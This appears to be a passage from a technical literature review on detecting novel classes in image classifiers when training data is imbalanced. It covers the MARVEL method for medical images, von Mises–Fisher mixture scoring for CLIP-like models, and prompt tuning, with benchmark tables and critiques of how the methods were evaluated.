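### Keeping rare lesions among the known classes

The same type of lesion can be a known class in one test and a novel class in another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) uses dermatofibromas and vascular lesions as its novel classes because they have the fewest images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. Mohseni and colleagues treat both as known.

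Mohseni and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known condition and reject an image if no classifier's score exceeds its own threshold. They choose the thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The thresholds improved balanced accuracy by 0.68 points even when the test set contained no novel images, but they lowered ordinary accuracy when there were few novel images. The thresholds for rare conditions are also uncertain, since the validation set has only 28 dermatofibromas and 40 vascular lesions.

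Mehta and colleagues (2022) combine prototypes with mixing, which blends two training images into one. They blend images from the middle and tail classes, so rare lesions appear in more training examples and are still treated as known. Prototypes and mixing both use relations between samples, but mixing can't add a form of the disease that is missing from the original images. Anudeep and Sundaresan criticise this approach for reducing detection to recognising new classes, but new classes are by far the hardest test in their own experiments.

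### How MARVEL works

MARVEL, the method Anudeep and Sundaresan released in July 2026, also keeps rare classes known. It starts from a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet and rescales each image's features x to length 1. Like PATT, it gives each class c a von Mises–Fisher distribution with a mean direction $\mu_c$ and a concentration $\kappa_c$. The logit of the class is

$$\ell_c(x) = \log\frac{C(\kappa_c)}{C(\|\kappa_c\mu_c+x\|)}$$

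where C is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1. This is the logarithm of the average in PATT's loss, with a temperature of 1. An image gets a high logit if it would closely match samples drawn from the class's distribution.

Anudeep and Sundaresan prove that the logit approaches the plain cosine similarity $\mu_c\cdot x$ as the concentration grows. They argue that at lower concentrations the boundaries between classes can curve, which should help with irregular classes. However, the boundary between two classes can curve only if their concentrations differ. If the concentrations are equal, both logits increase with cosine similarity in the same way, so the class whose direction is closer to $x$ always has the higher logit and the boundary is straight.

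MARVEL trains three such classifiers, called experts, on the same features. They differ in how strongly logit adjustment favours rare classes during training, with τ set to 0, 1 and 2. When the largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest, the adjustments for these two classes differ by 0, 3.9 or 7.8. The printed formula keeps every logit between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range to overcome the two larger differences, so the code probably multiplies the logits by a scale factor. To classify an image, MARVEL averages the three experts' probabilities.

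Each expert also has an outlier class. A fourth classifier, the outlier expert, is a single linear layer trained only to distinguish known images from auxiliary outliers. The OOD score gives half the weight to this expert and half to the average outlier-class probability of the other three.

MARVEL uses relations between samples only through each class's direction and concentration, which summarise the class's training images much as a prototype does. It never compares two images directly, and at test time it scores each image by itself.

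### New diseases and new kinds of picture

Anudeep and Sundaresan thinned each of three medical image collections to an imbalance ratio of 50. RFMiD contains photographs of the retina, ISIC 2019 contains images of skin lesions, and NCT-CRC contains images of stained colon tissue. Their rarest known classes have 4, 72 and 170 training images, respectively. The auxiliary outliers are everyday pictures from 100 ImageNet classes.

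They tested five kinds of input: unseen classes from the same collection, artificially degraded images, two other medical datasets and everyday photographs. Only the first is a clean test of recognising a novel class. A blurred picture of a known disease still shows a known disease, so a detector that accepts it isn't necessarily wrong. The table gives the AUROC for unseen classes and the average over all five kinds:

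| Method | RFMiD, unseen | ISIC, unseen | NCT-CRC, unseen | RFMiD, average | ISIC, average | NCT-CRC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 53.60 | 44.81 | 61.02 | 70.77 | 67.87 | 72.44 |
| PASCL | 54.83 | 44.69 | 53.58 | 79.09 | 80.94 | 81.60 |
| EAT | 58.67 | 47.81 | 62.49 | 72.19 | 79.32 | 83.10 |
| PATT | 50.05 | 53.35 | 55.81 | 75.61 | 66.09 | 71.19 |
| COCL | 53.23 | 49.18 | 52.39 | 87.38 | 82.31 | 82.19 |
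| MARVEL | 59.85 | 54.04 | 69.18 | 91.09 | 87.23 | 90.49 |

MARVEL has the highest AUROC in every column, but its scores for unseen classes are low. On ISIC, with a threshold that accepts 95% of known lesions, it also accepts 94.68% of unseen ones, close to the 95% that guessing would give. Anudeep and Sundaresan found its AUROC lead on unseen classes statistically significant only on NCT-CRC.

The training outliers are a likely cause, because a network can separate everyday photographs from medical images without learning how one lesion differs from another. Roy and colleagues used skin diseases as training outliers and reached an AUROC of 79.4 on unseen conditions, though on a different dataset.

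The outliers may also explain PASCL's results. Its average AUROC is 8 to 13 points higher than OE's, but on unseen classes it is 1.2 points higher on RFMiD, 0.1 lower on ISIC and 7.4 lower on NCT-CRC. Its contrastive loss pushes rare lesions away from everyday photographs, which does little to help it detect new kinds of lesion.

The largest improvement Anudeep and Sundaresan report for MARVEL is a 36.90-point cut in average FPR95 on NCT-CRC, measured against EAT, which has the second-highest AUROC. COCL has a much lower FPR95 than EAT, and MARVEL's advantage over COCL is 15.56 points. The list of ISIC classes also includes melanoma as both known and novel, and squamous cell carcinoma as neither, so either the list is wrong or the test is flawed.

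MARVEL's advantage in classification is clearer. Its balanced accuracy is 50.52% on RFMiD (6.6 points above the next best method), 67.18% on ISIC (1.0 point above) and 89.38% on NCT-CRC (5.0 points above).

Removing the outlier expert lowers AUROC by 9 to 11 points on all three datasets. Replacing the new logit with an ordinary von Mises–Fisher one lowers it by 8.4 points on RFMiD, 4.3 on ISIC and 0.2 on NCT-CRC. Going from one expert to three raises AUROC by roughly 3 to 8 points, but adding a fourth lowers it by 2 to 5. Some of the gain from three experts may come from averaging several classifiers. Roy and colleagues raised AUROC from 79.4 to 81.6 by averaging five networks trained in the same way.

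The k-th neighbour distance did badly on MARVEL's features, with AUROCs of 69.82, 69.90 and 72.27, between 15 and 21 points below MARVEL's own score. The Mahalanobis distance did about as badly. These figures, like those for the other components, seem to be averages over all five kinds of input, so we can't tell from them which components help with new diseases.

### Rare concepts in image–text models

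CLIP and similar models learn from huge collections of captioned images. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a truck". The text's features are the same whether a user has 50 pictures of trucks or 5,000, so a shortage of examples in the user's own data matters less. A bias toward common concepts can remain, because some concepts are also rare in the captioned images and because a score fitted to uneven data can reintroduce the bias.

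Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, studied the second problem. An earlier method, W-CLIP, fits a single Gaussian to CLIP's features and treats low-probability images as novel. Its score depends on the distance from the overall average, so an unusual but valid concept looks novel. Yu and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions:

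$$p(u) = \sum_k \pi_k\, C(\kappa_k)\exp(\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot u)$$

Here u is the feature vector after the method evens out its variation in different directions and rescales it to length 1. Each component k covers a group of similar images, and $\pi_k$ is its share of the total. Fitting alternates between assigning images to components and updating the components, so it uses relations between samples without class labels. It can also give a rare concept its own component.

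The known images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the novel ones from OpenImages. BLIP-2 and CoCa are two other models trained on images and text.

| Model | Known images | FPR95, Gaussian | FPR95, mixture | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 67.76 | 48.00 | 86.00 | 89.52 |
| CLIP | Rare concepts | 75.05 | 33.48 | 78.42 | 91.57 |
| BLIP-2 | All | 32.02 | 25.32 | 93.52 | 95.22 |
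| BLIP-2 | Rare concepts | 46.65 | 45.57 | 84.73 | 91.97 |
| CoCa | All | 86.23 | 66.14 | 81.95 | 85.86 |
| CoCa | Rare concepts | 92.12 | 80.02 | 65.88 | 80.68 |

The mixture improves every result, but with BLIP-2 and CoCa, results are still worse on rare concepts than on the full set. CoCa's FPR95 of 80.02% is too high for practical use. The weights $\pi_k$ may partly explain the gap. If a rare concept's component has the same shape as a common one's but a hundredth of the weight, its images score lower by log 100, or about 4.6.

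The comparison also favours the mixture because Yu and colleagues fitted it to the same COCO validation images they then used as known test images. They used 500 components in a related experiment and kept their settings fixed across tasks. With 5,000 images, that is about ten per component, so each known test image influences the component used to score it. A single Gaussian can't fit individual images nearly as closely.

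Detectors based on class names avoid this problem, and they don't seem to penalise rare concepts. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes and many other names. In Yu and colleagues' tests with CLIP, its AUROC was 85.64 on all known images and 91.35 on rare concepts, 0.22 points below the mixture. The extra names may not match the novel images that arrive. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason AdaNeg also learns from likely novel images during testing.

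### Tuning on uneven data

Training on a user's own images can bring the bias back. Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's network fixed and learns a few extra input vectors from labelled examples. According to *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2026), tuning on imbalanced data tends to overfit head classes and underfit tail classes.

*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that prompt tuning improved the separation of known and novel images, but detection got much worse when the known images came from classes missing from the tuning data. The paper attributes this to the model forgetting some of what it learned in pre-training. A class with five tuning images is nearly missing, so it could suffer in the same way.

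The usual tests of CLIP detectors can't show whether common classes crowd out rare ones during tuning, because their classes are equal or nearly equal in size. Li and colleagues list ImageNet-1K as a widely used source of in-distribution images, and its classes are nearly equal in size. *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025) tunes CLIP with 16 images per class, which reproduces the scarcity of a long tail but not the imbalance.
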